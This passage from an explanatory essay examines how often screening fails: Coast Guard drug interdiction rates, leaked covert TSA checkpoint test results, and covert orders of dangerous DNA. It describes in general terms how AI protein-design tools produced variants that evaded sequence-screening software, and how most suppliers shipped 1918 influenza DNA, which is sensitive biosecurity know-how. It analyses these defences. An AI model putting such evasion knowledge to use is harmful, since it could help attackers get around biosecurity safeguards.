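| 2020 | 7.4% | 10.0% |
| 2021 | 6.4% | 10.0% |
| 2022 | 5.1% | 10.0% |
| 2023 | 3.7% | 7.5% |
| 2024 | 4.0% | 7.5% |

The Coast Guard missed its target every year, although it lowered the target three times to make it more attainable. By 2024 the share of drugs it removed had fallen to about a third of the 2015 level, and the target had fallen by nearly half. GAO attributes the misses partly to ageing ships and aircraft, late replacements and a shortage of crew. Coast Guard officials also cited higher-priority missions and criminal organisations that changed tactics to avoid detection.

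The authorities know about much of the cocaine that gets through. In 2014 General John Kelly, who then led US forces in the region, told a Senate committee that he lacked the ships and aircraft to go after 74% of suspected maritime drug trafficking. "I simply sit and watch it go by," he said. The catch rate depends on both the chance of spotting a shipment and the chance of then intercepting it, and at sea the second was evidently very limited.

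Using known flow as the denominator can make the Coast Guard look worse for detecting more shipments. If it has no spare ships to chase the additional shipments, its removal rate falls, even though it still catches everything it would have caught before. DHS describes the same problem in its figures on unlawful border crossings, where better surveillance can offset a real rise in the share of people whom officers stop. But known flow also leaves out shipments that no agency hears about, which inflates the rate.

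The rate also covers only the drugs that the Coast Guard itself removes. Joint Interagency Task Force South, the military-led body that tracks smuggling in the region, reported that partner countries accounted for 54% of drug interdictions in fiscal year 2021 and 67% in 2023. If the Coast Guard made all the other interdictions, and the average load was the same for everyone, then all the forces together removed about 14% of the known flow in 2021 and 11% in 2023. Neither assumption is quite right, but the true total for the sea route must be well above the Coast Guard's own 4% to 6%.

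Coast Guard officials told GAO that neither this rate nor their other long-standing measure, the tonnage of cocaine removed, captures their efforts effectively. In fiscal years 2021 and 2022 they introduced four new measures of how well the Coast Guard uses the ships and aircraft it has on drug patrol. The officials have a point, since a captain can't control how much cocaine Colombia produces or how many ships headquarters sends. The new measures are useful to managers, but an agency could score well on all of them while nearly all the cocaine got past it, so the old rate is still the better measure of how much is stopped.

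### A sudden cut in patrols

In 2022 the Coast Guard began a surge operation to deal with a sharp rise in the number of people trying to reach the United States by sea from Haiti and Cuba. It diverted ships and aircraft from drug patrols for the operation. The shift had nothing to do with cocaine, so it provides a rough natural experiment on how seizures change when there is less screening.

According to GAO, the hours that ships and aircraft spent on drug interdiction fell by 62% between fiscal years 2021 and 2023. The number of drug seizures fell by 49%, from 218 to 112. The total weight of cocaine, marijuana and other drugs seized fell by 23%, from 143 tonnes to 110.

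The number of seizures therefore fell proportionally less than patrol hours, and the total weight seized fell less still. The average seizure grew from about 660 kilograms to about 980, and the weight seized per hour of patrol doubled. One likely explanation is that the Coast Guard gave up its least promising patrols first. The task force uses intelligence to direct ships and prefers to intercept smugglers close to South America, where loads are larger. If patrols have diminishing returns, restoring the lost hours, or doubling them, would also increase the weight seized less than proportionally.

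But the weight seized depends on how much cocaine is at sea, which seems to have grown. The removal rate, which accounts for this, fell by 42%, from 6.4% to 3.7%. By that measure, cutting patrols reduced interception much more than the tonnage suggests.

Even this comparison has serious problems. The removal rate had been falling by one or two percentage points a year since 2019, so some of the drop would probably have happened without the surge. Ships were also breaking down more often. According to Fox News' *Coast Guard rescues stranded boaters after vessel capsizes*, DHS's inspector general found that cutters were unavailable for a total of 2,058 days over three years, and blamed repairs and COVID-19 rules as well as the diversion to migrant patrols.

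Other navies, including those of Britain and the Netherlands, also partly filled the gap when the Coast Guard went from meeting 96% of the task force's requests for cutters in 2021 to meeting only half in 2023. On the rough figures above, the share of drugs removed by all forces fell from 14% to 11%. That is a drop of about a fifth, much smaller than the reduction in screening implied by the Coast Guard's own hours.

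Seapower's *Coast Guard Sets Record with Amount of Cocaine Seized in FY25* (2025) reports that the Coast Guard seized nearly 510,000 pounds of cocaine (about 231 tonnes) in fiscal year 2025. This was the most in its history and three times its annual average. An official quoted in *Major Drug Busts* (2025) attributed the surge to more ships and aircraft in the region. The Maritime Executive's *US Coast Guard Reports Best Year Ever for Cocaine Interdiction* (2025) credited both heavier patrols and the boom in cocaine production.

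We can't tell from a record tonnage alone which explanation is right. The Coast Guard seized 128 tonnes of all drugs in 2024, when its removal rate was 4%. If those drugs were all cocaine and the known flow stayed the same in 2025, the 231 tonnes seized that year would be a removal rate of about 7%. The true rate would be higher if the 2024 total included marijuana, and lower if the flow grew. Either way, the Coast Guard probably failed to seize most of the known cocaine flow even in its best year on record.

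### What smugglers do about it

Over a longer period, cocaine seizures have risen almost in step with manufacture. UNODC's *Cocaine manufacture and seizures*, part of the World Drug Report for 2026, gives a correlation of 0.95 between the two from 2005 to 2024, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Both reached record levels in 2024, after a decade in which manufacture more than quadrupled and seizures broadly kept pace.

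If authorities stop a constant 30% of a trade that quadruples, both the amount they seize and the amount that gets past them quadruple. Record seizures can therefore coincide with record supply. An enforcement agency might still read a constant interception rate as a success, since it has kept up with a booming trade.

The correlation can't show what causes what. More cocaine on the move gives authorities more to find, even if they try no harder. Producers may also make more to replace seized cocaine. Any two quantities that grow steadily for twenty years will be strongly correlated, even if neither affects the other.

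But replacing seized cocaine can explain only a small part of the growth in production. When authorities seize a share *i* of everything produced, producers have to make 1/(1 − *i*) times the amount they want to deliver. If *i* rises from 30% to 40%, they need to make 17% more to deliver the same amount. For replacement alone to explain a quadrupling of output, *i* would have had to rise from 30% to more than 82%. Nothing in the data suggests a rise that large, so a lot more cocaine must be reaching users.

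South America's share of the cocaine seized worldwide rose from 40% in 1998 to 64% in 2024, as governments put more effort into stopping cocaine before it left the region. Seizing it near its source makes sense if loads there are larger and easier to find, but that is also where traffickers can replace it most cheaply.

Traffickers have meanwhile moved their routes, a form of displacement on a very large scale. Over two decades, UNODC recorded a shift in seizures from the Caribbean towards Central America, as cocaine bound for North America moved to the Pacific. Traffickers also increasingly used a route to Europe through West Africa until about 2007, after which its use declined.

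In the latest shift, cocaine seizures fell sharply at Antwerp and Rotterdam in 2024 and rose at many smaller European ports, according to UNODC's *Cocaine seizures in focus*. Belgium had reported the largest seizures in Europe in previous years, but in 2024 Spain reported the most, followed by France. This is consistent with tighter controls at the two big ports having pushed traffickers elsewhere.

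South American authorities also seized more container shipments bound for major European destinations in 2024, so another possible explanation is that some cocaine headed for Antwerp never left South America. Seizures are a poor guide to where drugs are going, because they depend on where people look. A fall in seizures at one port can mean that smugglers have moved elsewhere, that they have become better at avoiding detection, or that customs officers have been busy with something else.

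Seizure data alone can't show whether seizures fell because less of a drug arrived or because traffickers changed how they shipped it, but data on drug use can help. Cocaine seizures in the United States began to fall in 2005, and cocaine use later fell too, so UNODC concluded that less of the drug was arriving. In Western and Central Europe, seizures fell by about half in the years after 2006 while use stayed stable. Based on a Europol study, UNODC suggested that traffickers there had changed how they shipped the drug.

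### Seizures as a tax

Seizing more cocaine might raise its price even if it doesn't keep the drug out. Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman made this argument in *Risks and Prices*, their 1986 economic analysis of drug enforcement. In their account, smugglers must be paid for the risk of losing a load, going to prison or being robbed. By adding to these risks, enforcement raises the price of drugs, much as a tax would, and users buy somewhat less.

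The size of the tax depends on what it costs to replace the seized drugs. In an invented example, a kilogram of cocaine costs $2,000 in South America, smugglers spend $8,000 to ship it, and dealers sell it in small amounts for a total of $100,000. If authorities seize a share *i* of all shipments, smugglers have to send 1/(1 − *i*) kilograms for each one that arrives, so a delivered kilogram costs them $10,000/(1 − *i*).

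| Share seized | Cost per kilogram delivered | Cost that seizures add | Added cost as a share of a $100,000 street price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $11,100 | $1,100 | 1% |
| 20% | $12,500 | $2,500 | 2.5% |
| 50% | $20,000 | $10,000 | 10% |
| 80% | $50,000 | $40,000 | 40% |
| 90% | $100,000 | $90,000 | 90% |

Doubling the interdiction rate from 10% to 20% would be a major achievement for any coast guard, but in this example it adds only about $1,400 to the cost of a kilogram of cocaine that sells for $100,000. Seizures raise the cost substantially only at rates far above those the United States has achieved at sea or at its ports. This is because the cocaine is still cheap when authorities seize it. Most of the street price pays for the risks and labour of the people who sell it after it arrives.

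The result depends on an assumption about how dealers set prices. If each dealer down the chain adds a fixed dollar amount, an extra $1,400 at the border is an extra $1,400 on the street, or 1.4%. If each dealer instead adds a fixed percentage to the price they paid, a 12.5% rise at the border becomes a 12.5% rise on the street. Interdiction raises the street price about nine times as much under the second assumption, and much of the argument over its value is about which assumption is closer to the truth.

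The example also leaves out the risk of prison. Crews who face a higher risk of arrest will ask for more money, which adds to the tax even when the lost cocaine is cheap. In terms of the retry formula, a seizure may end a crew member's career, but it usually doesn't end the organisation's campaign, because the organisation can absorb the loss and hire another crew. A similar tax may or may not deter someone who wants one dangerous answer from an AI model and has no profit to protect.

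Enforcement has to grow as fast as the drug trade to keep the tax it imposes on each kilogram from falling. If production quadruples and authorities still seize the same share, the cost of lost loads per delivered kilogram doesn't change. But if the number of smugglers imprisoned stays the same, the prison risk attached to each kilogram falls by three quarters.

The government also spends a lot to impose this tax. Drug interdiction cost the Coast Guard an average of about $1.2 billion a year from 2015 to 2024. It seized 110 to 143 tonnes a year between 2021 and 2023, which works out to roughly $8,000 to $11,000 a kilogram. At the invented prices above, smugglers lose about the same amount per kilogram, including shipping, when a load is seized. This comparison leaves out any smuggling that the patrols deter, which could be worth more than the drugs they seize.

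If enforcement works as a tax, users should pay more for cocaine when enforcement tightens. This should be tested with the price per pure gram, because dealers can raise the real price by diluting the drug without changing the asking price. A gram that sells for $100 costs $125 per pure gram at 80% purity and $200 at 50%. UNODC notes that short-term changes in a market show up first in purity, while prices tend to stay stable for longer.

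The official US figures run out just when they would be most useful. UNODC has quarterly price and purity data from US authorities for 2005 to 2018. From 2019 it has very little US price data, often repeats the last known value for later years, and has no purity-adjusted prices. A flat line in its recent US series may therefore reflect only missing data. Its average for 17 Western European countries also fills gaps with older or interpolated values, so it is weak evidence of what happened in any one year.

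So prices don't provide a good test of the effects of the diversion of patrols in 2022 or the record seizures of 2025. The quantities sold offer a hint, because if seizures acted as a tax heavy enough to shrink the market, producers should have found it hard to sell four times as much cocaine as they did ten years earlier. Either the tax was light, or demand grew enough to outweigh it. In 2009, Columbia University's National Center on Addiction and Substance Abuse said that seizures may affect the availability and price of a particular drug, but it found no evidence that they reduced substance abuse and addiction overall. The US government had recently been spending $2.6 billion a year on disrupting drug shipments.

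## What have covert tests of airport checkpoints found?

Inspectors who test airport checkpoints know how many forbidden items got through, unlike analysts who estimate drug flows. In the best-known US tests, in 2015, almost all the items got through.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs or oversees screening at about 440 US airports. Its own staff test the checkpoints, and so does the Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the Department of Homeland Security. A tester poses as a passenger and tries to take a weapon or a fake bomb through. In TSA's national tests at the time of GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008), inspectors typically told the airport police about half an hour ahead and TSA's local director five minutes ahead, and asked both not to warn the screening officers. The checkpoint passed if an officer found the item and failed if the tester got into the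 departure area with it.

### Sixty-seven out of seventy

Officials who had been briefed on the Inspector General's 2015 report leaked the result to ABC News. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that checkpoints had failed 67 of 70 tests, or 95.7%, which most accounts give as 95%.

The government classified the full report as Secret and hasn't published the count, but officials have more or less acknowledged that the failure rate was high. TSA's new head, Neffenger, told senators that the rate had "greatly disturbed" him. The Inspector General, John Roth, said the rate didn't surprise his office or TSA because TSA's own tests had shown similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

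Seventy tests is a small sample, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 2% to 12%. This interval assumes the tests were independent. They were not fully independent, because they took place at only eight airports, about nine tests at each, so a few bad airports could have skewed the total. But Roth (2015), in *TSA*, testified that the results were consistent across every airport, including some that used private screeners.

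The interval also accounts only for chance. In 2008 GAO called the results of TSA's national tests a "snapshot" that couldn't serve as a measure of performance, because TSA hadn't used probability sampling. The 2015 figure needs similar caution because nobody outside government knows how the Inspector General's office chose the items or the ways of carrying them, and a different mix might have given a quite different rate.

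The Inspector General tested checkpoints again in 2017, this time at 20 airports. The public summary, *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (DHS OIG, 2017), lists types of weakness but gives no failure rate. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cites a source familiar with the classified report, who said checkpoints failed more than half the time. When ABC News asked whether the rate was 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." The source also called the result an improvement on 2015.

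If the 2017 round also had 70 tests, a failure rate of 80% would have an interval of about 69% to 88%, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain the fall from 96%. But the number of tests isn't public, and we don't know whether they were as hard as the earlier ones. Taken at face value, the figures show that the catch rate rose nearly fivefold, from about 4% to about 20%, though about four in five testers still got through.

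The failure rates that people still quote are nine and eleven years old. In an interview for Newsweek (Rahmanan, 2026, *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*), the aviation security specialist Jeffrey Price warns against judging today's checkpoints by these figures, because equipment and procedures have changed. That is fair, but no failure rate from a later round seems to have become public. The Inspector General issued another report on checkpoints in November 2025, but it is classified.

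### Auditors or "super terrorists"?

The meaning of a 96% failure rate depends on how skilled the testers were. In 2013 John Pistole, then head of the TSA, told Congress that the agency's own red team were "super terrorists" who knew its protocols exactly and could do things that even the best real terrorists couldn't. After the 2015 leak, Homeland Security officials implied something similar about the Inspector General's testers.

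The Washington Times (2015) reported that Roth contradicted them at a Senate hearing. His testers were auditors from his office, and he later described them as having no "special knowledge or training". His account deserves more weight because he employed the testers and the department had an embarrassing result to explain.

The testers were auditors rather than experts, so their success rate may be closer to a minimum for attackers who study the checkpoint and rehearse. If the testers had been experts, their success rate would have been close to the worst case, and most real attackers would do less well.

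The comparison isn't perfect, because a tester has less reason to look nervous than someone who faces prison or death. The public accounts also don't explain who designed the fake bombs. In TSA's own tests, different people plan the test and carry the items, so an office worker can carry out an expert's plan. GAO found in 2008 that the inspectors on these teams often included program analysts and administrative staff. By the time of GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), specialists at headquarters were building the test items and preparing the bags, and testers had to have a detailed story about their trip.

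Real attackers can divide the work in the same way. The man who tried to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 carried a device that Al Qaeda had supplied. An attacker doesn't need to be an expert if an expert will help, much as a novice can use someone else's universal jailbreak.

In ordinary covert tests, the auditors were also screened as passengers whom nobody had reason to suspect, just as attackers missing from watch lists would be. Roth pointed out that 17 of the 19 September 11 hijackers were unknown to the intelligence agencies. TSA searches passengers on its watch lists more thoroughly, and GAO reports that officers tend to find more of the test items in those searches.

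### Why so much got through

Roth blamed equipment, procedures and human error, and said that his auditors found some layers of security "simply missing". *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations* (Bumgardner, 2019), by a senior auditor in his office, draws on four rounds of tests since 2014. It reports that people were often complacent or didn't think critically, that procedures were often vague, which left gaps, and that the technology had limits.

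These failures compound because finding a hidden item may require several steps to all work. Suppose a machine flags 60% of hidden weapons, an officer follows up properly on 60% of the flags, and the search that follows finds the weapon 60% of the time. The checkpoint catches only 22% of the weapons. A perfect machine would raise this only to 36%. Roth told Congress that the best technology is useless without the right people, and that people need the right procedures.

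TSA spent $540 million on checked baggage screening equipment and $11 million on training between 2009 and 2014. The Inspector General's office then repeated its covert tests and found no improvement.

Neffenger also blamed his agency's priorities. At a hearing in September 2015, he said that TSA had emphasized speed and efficiency too much and security too little, according to The Washington Times. This is the same trade-off between catch rate and false positives as in AI screening, except that false positives cause queues instead of refused requests. TSA screened 2.1 billion carry-on bags in 2025, according to testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). If officers searched one more bag in every hundred by hand, they would do 21 million more searches a year. At three minutes each, that is about a million hours of work, which covert tests don't measure.

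### Tests the officers could see coming

A covert test is useful only if the officers don't know about it, and TSA has had trouble keeping tests secret. When the Inspector General's staff tested access to secure areas at several airports in 2006, TSA officials revealed the methods and a description of one tester, according to Defense Daily.

GAO's 2019 audit shows how much secrecy can affect test results. TSA was running two sets of tests with the same scenarios, one by staff based at airports and the other by visiting teams managed from headquarters. GAO analysed about 15,600 tests from fiscal year 2017 and the first half of 2018. At checkpoints, catch rates were higher in the airport-run tests in all three six-month periods, and the gap was wider than TSA's quality standard allowed.

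GAO staff also watched 22 of these tests in person. Officers passed every airport-run test that GAO saw but failed many of the headquarters-run ones. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the test. At another, an officer told GAO that colleagues often recognised a test because the airport used the same bag every time.

Meanwhile, TSA was reporting catch rates from the airport-run tests to the White House budget office each quarter as a measure of its performance. According to the web page for GAO's *Aviation Security*, TSA then reviewed its data, concluded that neither set of tests was reliable enough for national analysis, and introduced a new process in 2020.

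Test results also depend on what counts as a failure. In the checked-baggage tests that GAO described in 2008, TSA excluded any failure that its inspectors blamed on malfunctioning equipment, because it wanted to measure the officers' performance. Excluding those failures was reasonable for deciding who needed training, but it overstated how well the whole system worked, because a real bomb would still have got through.

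TSA's separate Inspection office uses better methods. In 2016 it began choosing airports at random and stopped sending testers back to the same airport too soon. It ran one scenario 280 times at larger airports, which gives a margin of error of at most about 6 percentage points either way, compared with 12 for a sample of 70. The results are secret, but they are probably the best evidence on US checkpoints.

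### What happened to the weaknesses

Between 2003 and mid-2007, TSA's inspectors made 43 recommendations to the office that ran the checkpoints. GAO found in 2008 that the office had acted on 25 of them but had no process for retesting to see whether the changes had worked. The inspectors also didn't systematically record why checkpoints failed. They told GAO that a failure can have several causes, and that when a fake bomb sets off no alarm, the problem may be the fake itself.

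TSA set up a process in 2015 to make sure that someone took responsibility for each weakness. By September 2018, TSA inspectors had submitted nine weaknesses, three of which concerned checkpoints or baggage. TSA had closed only one of the nine, because another office had changed a policy. Two had been open for more than two years.

The Inspector General's recommendations have had mixed success:

| Inspector General's report | What the testers tried to get past | Public failure rate | Recommendations |
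|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | Checked-baggage screening | None | 5, of which 4 closed by June 2019 |
| September 2015 | Checkpoints at 8 airports | About 96%, from a leak | 1, closed by June 2019 |
| September 2017 | Checkpoints at 20 airports | Around 80%, from a leak | 8, of which 1 closed by June 2019 |
| February 2019 | Access controls at 9 airports | None | 6, none closed by June 2019 |
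| November 2025 | Checkpoints | None | Number not public, all open in March 2026 |

In the most recent case, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security had restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership. For months, TSA could not read about the problem it had to fix. Kristi Noem, then the department's secretary, had told lawmakers that TSA had already carried out every recommendation. The Inspector General wrote on 4 March that he had received no evidence of this.

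These delays matter because adversaries can act without waiting for a committee. If a weakness stays open for two years, it is worth their effort to find it and tell others about it.

### Forgotten guns

Checkpoints do find many weapons. Officers stopped 6,678 guns in 2024, about 94% of them loaded, according to TSA (2025). Aviation24.be reported the rate as 7.4 guns per million passengers.

Almost none of these passengers could have been planning an attack. If even one in a hundred had been, officers would have foiled 67 armed attacks in a single year, and the news would have reported it. Most had presumably forgotten the gun was in their bag.

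Nobody has published an estimate of how many forgotten guns officers miss. If officers found only 4% of them in 2024, the same rate as in the 2015 tests, passengers carried about another 150,000 through checkpoints that year. That number seems implausibly high. Someone who has forgotten a gun does nothing to hide it, so officers probably catch careless passengers at a much higher rate than testers.

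A high catch rate for careless people can hide a very low one for prepared people. Suppose 7,400 careless passengers and 10 prepared attackers bring guns to checkpoints in a year, and officers stop 90% of the careless passengers. The overall catch rate is then 90%, to the nearest percentage point, whether officers stop all ten attackers or none. Finding thousands of guns shows that checkpoints disarm many careless people, which is useful because a loaded gun can go off in a cabin, but it is almost no evidence of how well checkpoints stop prepared attackers.

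### Does the checkpoint deter people?

Defenders of checkpoints reply that most of the benefit comes from deterring attacks. Price asks how anyone could count the attacks that screening deterred. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, who coined the term "security theater", told Rahmanan that the most important improvements after September 11 were stronger cockpit doors and passengers who know they have to fight back. Price answers that passengers may not realise a hijacking is under way, and a locked cockpit can't stop a bomb.

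If checkpoints catch one prepared attacker in five, which is roughly the leaked 2017 rate, the chance that officers would catch all of five such attackers is about 1 in 3,000. So officers finding prepared attackers' weapons can't be the main reason the United States has gone 25 years without another September 11. Either few prepared people tried, or something other than the checkpoint stopped them. If few tried, deterrence is one possible reason.

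The best historical evidence that screening deters attackers comes from the early 1970s. The US government began screening all passengers and their bags in January 1973, and hijackings of US airlines fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973. That drop is much too large to be chance. Price argues that even the primitive screening of the time deterred hijackers. But there was another change in February 1973, when the United States and Cuba, where many hijackers wanted to go, agreed to punish them or send them back.

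A modest catch rate can deter people who have a lot to lose. Under the inspection-game rule, a 4% chance of detection deters someone only if getting caught would be more than 22 times as bad for them as success would be good. At 20%, getting caught only has to be more than four times as bad. The improvement between 2015 and 2017 could have deterred quite a few people, if they knew about it and weighed the odds this way.

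An attacker who expects to die has little reason to fear prison. Checkpoints didn't deter the September 11 hijackers, the Christmas Day bomber or Richard Reid, who boarded a flight to Miami with explosives and failed only because passengers and crew stepped in. The group behind such an attacker can still lose a recruit, a device and the element of surprise, so a checkpoint may deter the planners more than the attacker. It may also push them towards places with no checkpoint. The 2013 Boston Marathon bombing fits that pattern, though there is no sign that the bombers had considered an aircraft first.

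The 2015 leak accidentally tested deterrence by making public that checkpoints had missed 67 of 70 forbidden items. If fear of detection had been the main thing stopping attackers, attempts should have risen, and most would have got past the checkpoint. No wave of attacks on US flights followed. Would-be attackers may have doubted the figure or assumed that TSA had fixed the problem. But most crowded places in the United States have no checkpoint, and bombings there are rare too, so a shortage of attackers probably explains a good part of the safety record.

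## How often do dangerous DNA orders get through?

In the best-known covert test of DNA suppliers, in 2023, researchers ordered DNA from a pandemic influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped it. The suppliers did about as badly as airport screeners did in the 2015 tests. According to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, there is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon, so there are no known attacks to learn from.

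A dangerous order may get through because the supplier has no screening software, because the software misses it, or because staff dismiss the software's warning. The result therefore doesn't mean that screening software misses 95% of dangerous orders. The three kinds of failure need different remedies, and some are much better documented than others.

### Why suppliers check both the order and the customer

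Synthetic DNA is DNA that a company makes to order. Biologists use it constantly, including for gene therapies and vaccines. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has used it to build a synthetic Ebola virus so it could test treatments more quickly. Worry about misuse dates from 2002, when scientists announced that they had made poliovirus without starting from live virus.

According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), suppliers usually use software to compare each order with databases of genetic sequences, including those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If an order matches something dangerous, a human expert reviews it and the supplier checks the customer more closely, asking who they are, where they work and what they want the DNA for. The supplier then ships the order or refuses it, and can report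 a suspicious customer to the FBI.

A supplier can't tell from the order alone whether a buyer is dangerous, since a vaccine laboratory may need the same gene as an attacker. Checking only the customer wouldn't work well either, because suppliers would have to investigate every buyer in depth, and nearly all of them want something harmless. Screening software picks out the few orders that justify investigating the buyer. This makes DNA easier to screen than most laboratory supplies, since an order for something like pipettes gives no clue to what the buyer plans to do with them.

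Screening software is cheap, and some of it is free. Checking customers costs more because someone has to look up publications, employers and sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so the human check would add 7% to 20% to the price and the AI-assisted check less than 2%. Suppliers gain little from either check, since the benefit of preventing an attack goes to others.

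The chance of stopping a dangerous order depends on how many suppliers screen, how well their software detects dangerous sequences, and how well their staff respond to an alarm. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, the software detects 97% of dangerous orders, and staff respond properly to 90% of alarms. Someone who picks a supplier at random then has a 70% chance of being stopped on the first order. If only half of suppliers screen, the chance drops to 44%, and even perfect software would raise it only to 45%.

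### What the software catches

Screening software has traditionally looked for similarity to known dangerous sequences. AI protein-design tools could make this approach less reliable because they can produce a version of a protein that looks quite different from the original but may still do the same job.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a test led by Microsoft, with team members from DNA suppliers and screening-software developers. The team used freely available design software to generate variants of harmful proteins and ran them through the screening tools that suppliers use. Some of the tools couldn't detect the variants reliably, and thousands got through.

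The team then helped to patch the tools. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, from the same team, reports that the final versions detected an average of 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work. This is a good result, and it came before any known attack of this kind, but the 97% figure should be interpreted with care.

The detection rate is an average across tools, and a supplier may use only one. If three tools caught 99% of the variants and a fourth caught 91%, the average would be 97%, but a supplier using only the fourth tool would miss 9% of variants, three times the average of 3%. The rate is also measured per variant rather than per attacker.

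The team used computer predictions to judge which variants were most likely to work, and didn't make the harmful proteins in a laboratory. This could bias the result either way. If many of the missed 3% wouldn't work, the tools are better than the result suggests. There is some evidence for this, as IFP reports that a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way didn't reliably keep their function when researchers made them. But the team may also have ruled out some variants that would have worked, and the 97% doesn't cover those.

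The developers also designed the patches to stop an attack they had already seen, as Dalvi and colleagues did with their redesigned spam filter. The design tools in the Microsoft-led study date from about 2023, and newer ones may well produce variants that are harder to recognise.

In a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four of the patched tools on a harder version of the same task. Two detected the redesigned material robustly without further changes and exceeded the standard in the US government's screening framework. The other two improved after their developers upgraded them. Horvitz, who is Microsoft's chief scientific officer and worked on the first study, concluded that the tools were effective but that the field urgently needs other screening methods too.

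The software seems quite good, as long as someone keeps updating it. Two of the four tools needed another upgrade less than a year after the first study came out, and an upgrade helps only when suppliers install it. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) work at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that has backed DNA screening for years. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, they warn that advances in AI agents may leave many current screening protocols inadequate without further patches. They add that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would give it lower priority.

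IFP argues that evasion isn't the most urgent problem, because an attacker doesn't need to get past screening software if many suppliers don't run it.

### What happened when researchers placed orders

Covert tests of DNA suppliers go back at least to 2006, when a journalist from *The Guardian* had a small piece of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London. Scientists had helped him choose a piece that would pose as little danger as possible. The article led to calls for regulation, but one purchase isn't enough to estimate how often dangerous orders get through.

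In the much larger 2023 test, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), working with the FBI's approval, ordered DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who led the team, told a Senate committee that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped (*Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, 2024). Only one supplier spotted a possible hazard and asked for proof of approval, according to Quillette's *AI and the Bioweapon Threat* (2026), so the other supplier that didn't ship may have had an unrelated reason.

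The 95% confidence interval for the share of suppliers that would ship is about 82% to 99%, assuming the 38 in the sample were typical of the industry. Even at the low end, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would usually have succeeded on the first try.

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group whose members have agreed to screen, called the study misleading. Twelve of the companies tested were members. According to Epstein and colleagues, the IGSC replied that the suppliers knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened both the orders and the customer correctly.

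This is a serious objection. If a supplier shipped because it trusted MIT, the test partly measured that trust, and a stranger might have had more trouble getting the order filled. But Esvelt told the Senate that the person placing the orders had no ties to influenza research and claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments. If suppliers saw those details as well as the MIT connection, they had reason to question the customer as well as to trust them, and only one supplier is known to have asked questions.

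Esvelt testified that everything the suppliers did was legal, and the consortium says its members followed their procedures. If both are right, a supplier could follow the rules and still ship the DNA, so better compliance with those rules wouldn't have helped much. Esvelt also said the consortium had asked Congress to regulate the industry, because suppliers have nobody to tell them which researchers and projects are legitimate.

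The headline figure doesn't show why suppliers shipped the orders. A supplier may not have screened, may have screened and missed the match, or may have noticed the match and decided that the customer was acceptable. In one set of interviews that Epstein and colleagues describe, 18 screening companies said they treat every order as potentially dangerous until checks show otherwise. But the interviewers found that companies differed in how sensitive their screening was and how they monitored their own performance, which the interviewers blamed on a lack of standard oversight.

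Later tests could have cleared this up, but their results aren't public. IFP says several unpublished studies support the general finding that screening across the industry is inadequate to stop determined people. Its authors helped the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a group of researchers and companies, with one of these studies. They also reviewed evidence from two others, carried out in 2023 and 2024. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* sets out a plan to send suppliers orders that vary in risk, from customers with different backgrounds. This design could show whether a supplier fails to notice a dangerous order or notices it but fails to follow up, which the MIT figure can't show.

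The case for secrecy is strong, since a full report would tell attackers which suppliers to order from. But secrecy leaves outsiders relying on a few people's word. Sentinel Bio paid for the EBRC test, and Sentinel Bio staff who want mandatory screening wrote the IFP essay that describes the unpublished results. This doesn't make them wrong, and they say that the studies closely involved industry and government. But outsiders can't tell whether the later tests found 90% of suppliers shipping or 40%, because either could count as inadequate.

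The 2023 figure is also three years old. Developers have since patched the software, and suppliers have had reasons to improve. The public evidence supports saying that most suppliers failed one test in 2023, but not that 95% of dangerous orders get through today.

### How many suppliers need to screen?

Estimates of screening coverage depend on whether they count sales or companies. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, published in 2018, put the unscreened share of the market at about 20%, but the share of companies that didn't screen could have been much larger. If 20 companies out of 200 made 80% of all sales, and only those 20 screened, coverage would be 80% by sales but 10% by company. Coverage by company matters more because an attacker can choose which company to order from.

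IFP worked with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande in 2025 to model how much risk falls as the number of suppliers that screen rises. The model is a Markov chain, which follows someone from one stage to the next with a set probability for each move.

A would-be attacker may give up out of fear, or the police may intervene, before they place an order. Otherwise, they choose a supplier. They get the DNA if they can identify a supplier that doesn't screen, pick one by chance, or pick one that screens but misses the order. A supplier that catches the order may report them to the police. If they are neither arrested nor discouraged, they try again.

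According to the paper, patchy screening coverage has almost no benefit, and raising it from 10% to 20% makes no meaningful difference. The benefit rises quickly once coverage passes 50% to 60%. The paper's targets are covering 80% of companies by 2030 and having 90% of suppliers identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

A simplified version shows where this pattern comes from. Suppose nobody is deterred in advance, the attacker picks suppliers at random, and suppliers that screen catch 90% of dangerous orders. The retry formula from earlier then gives the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds:

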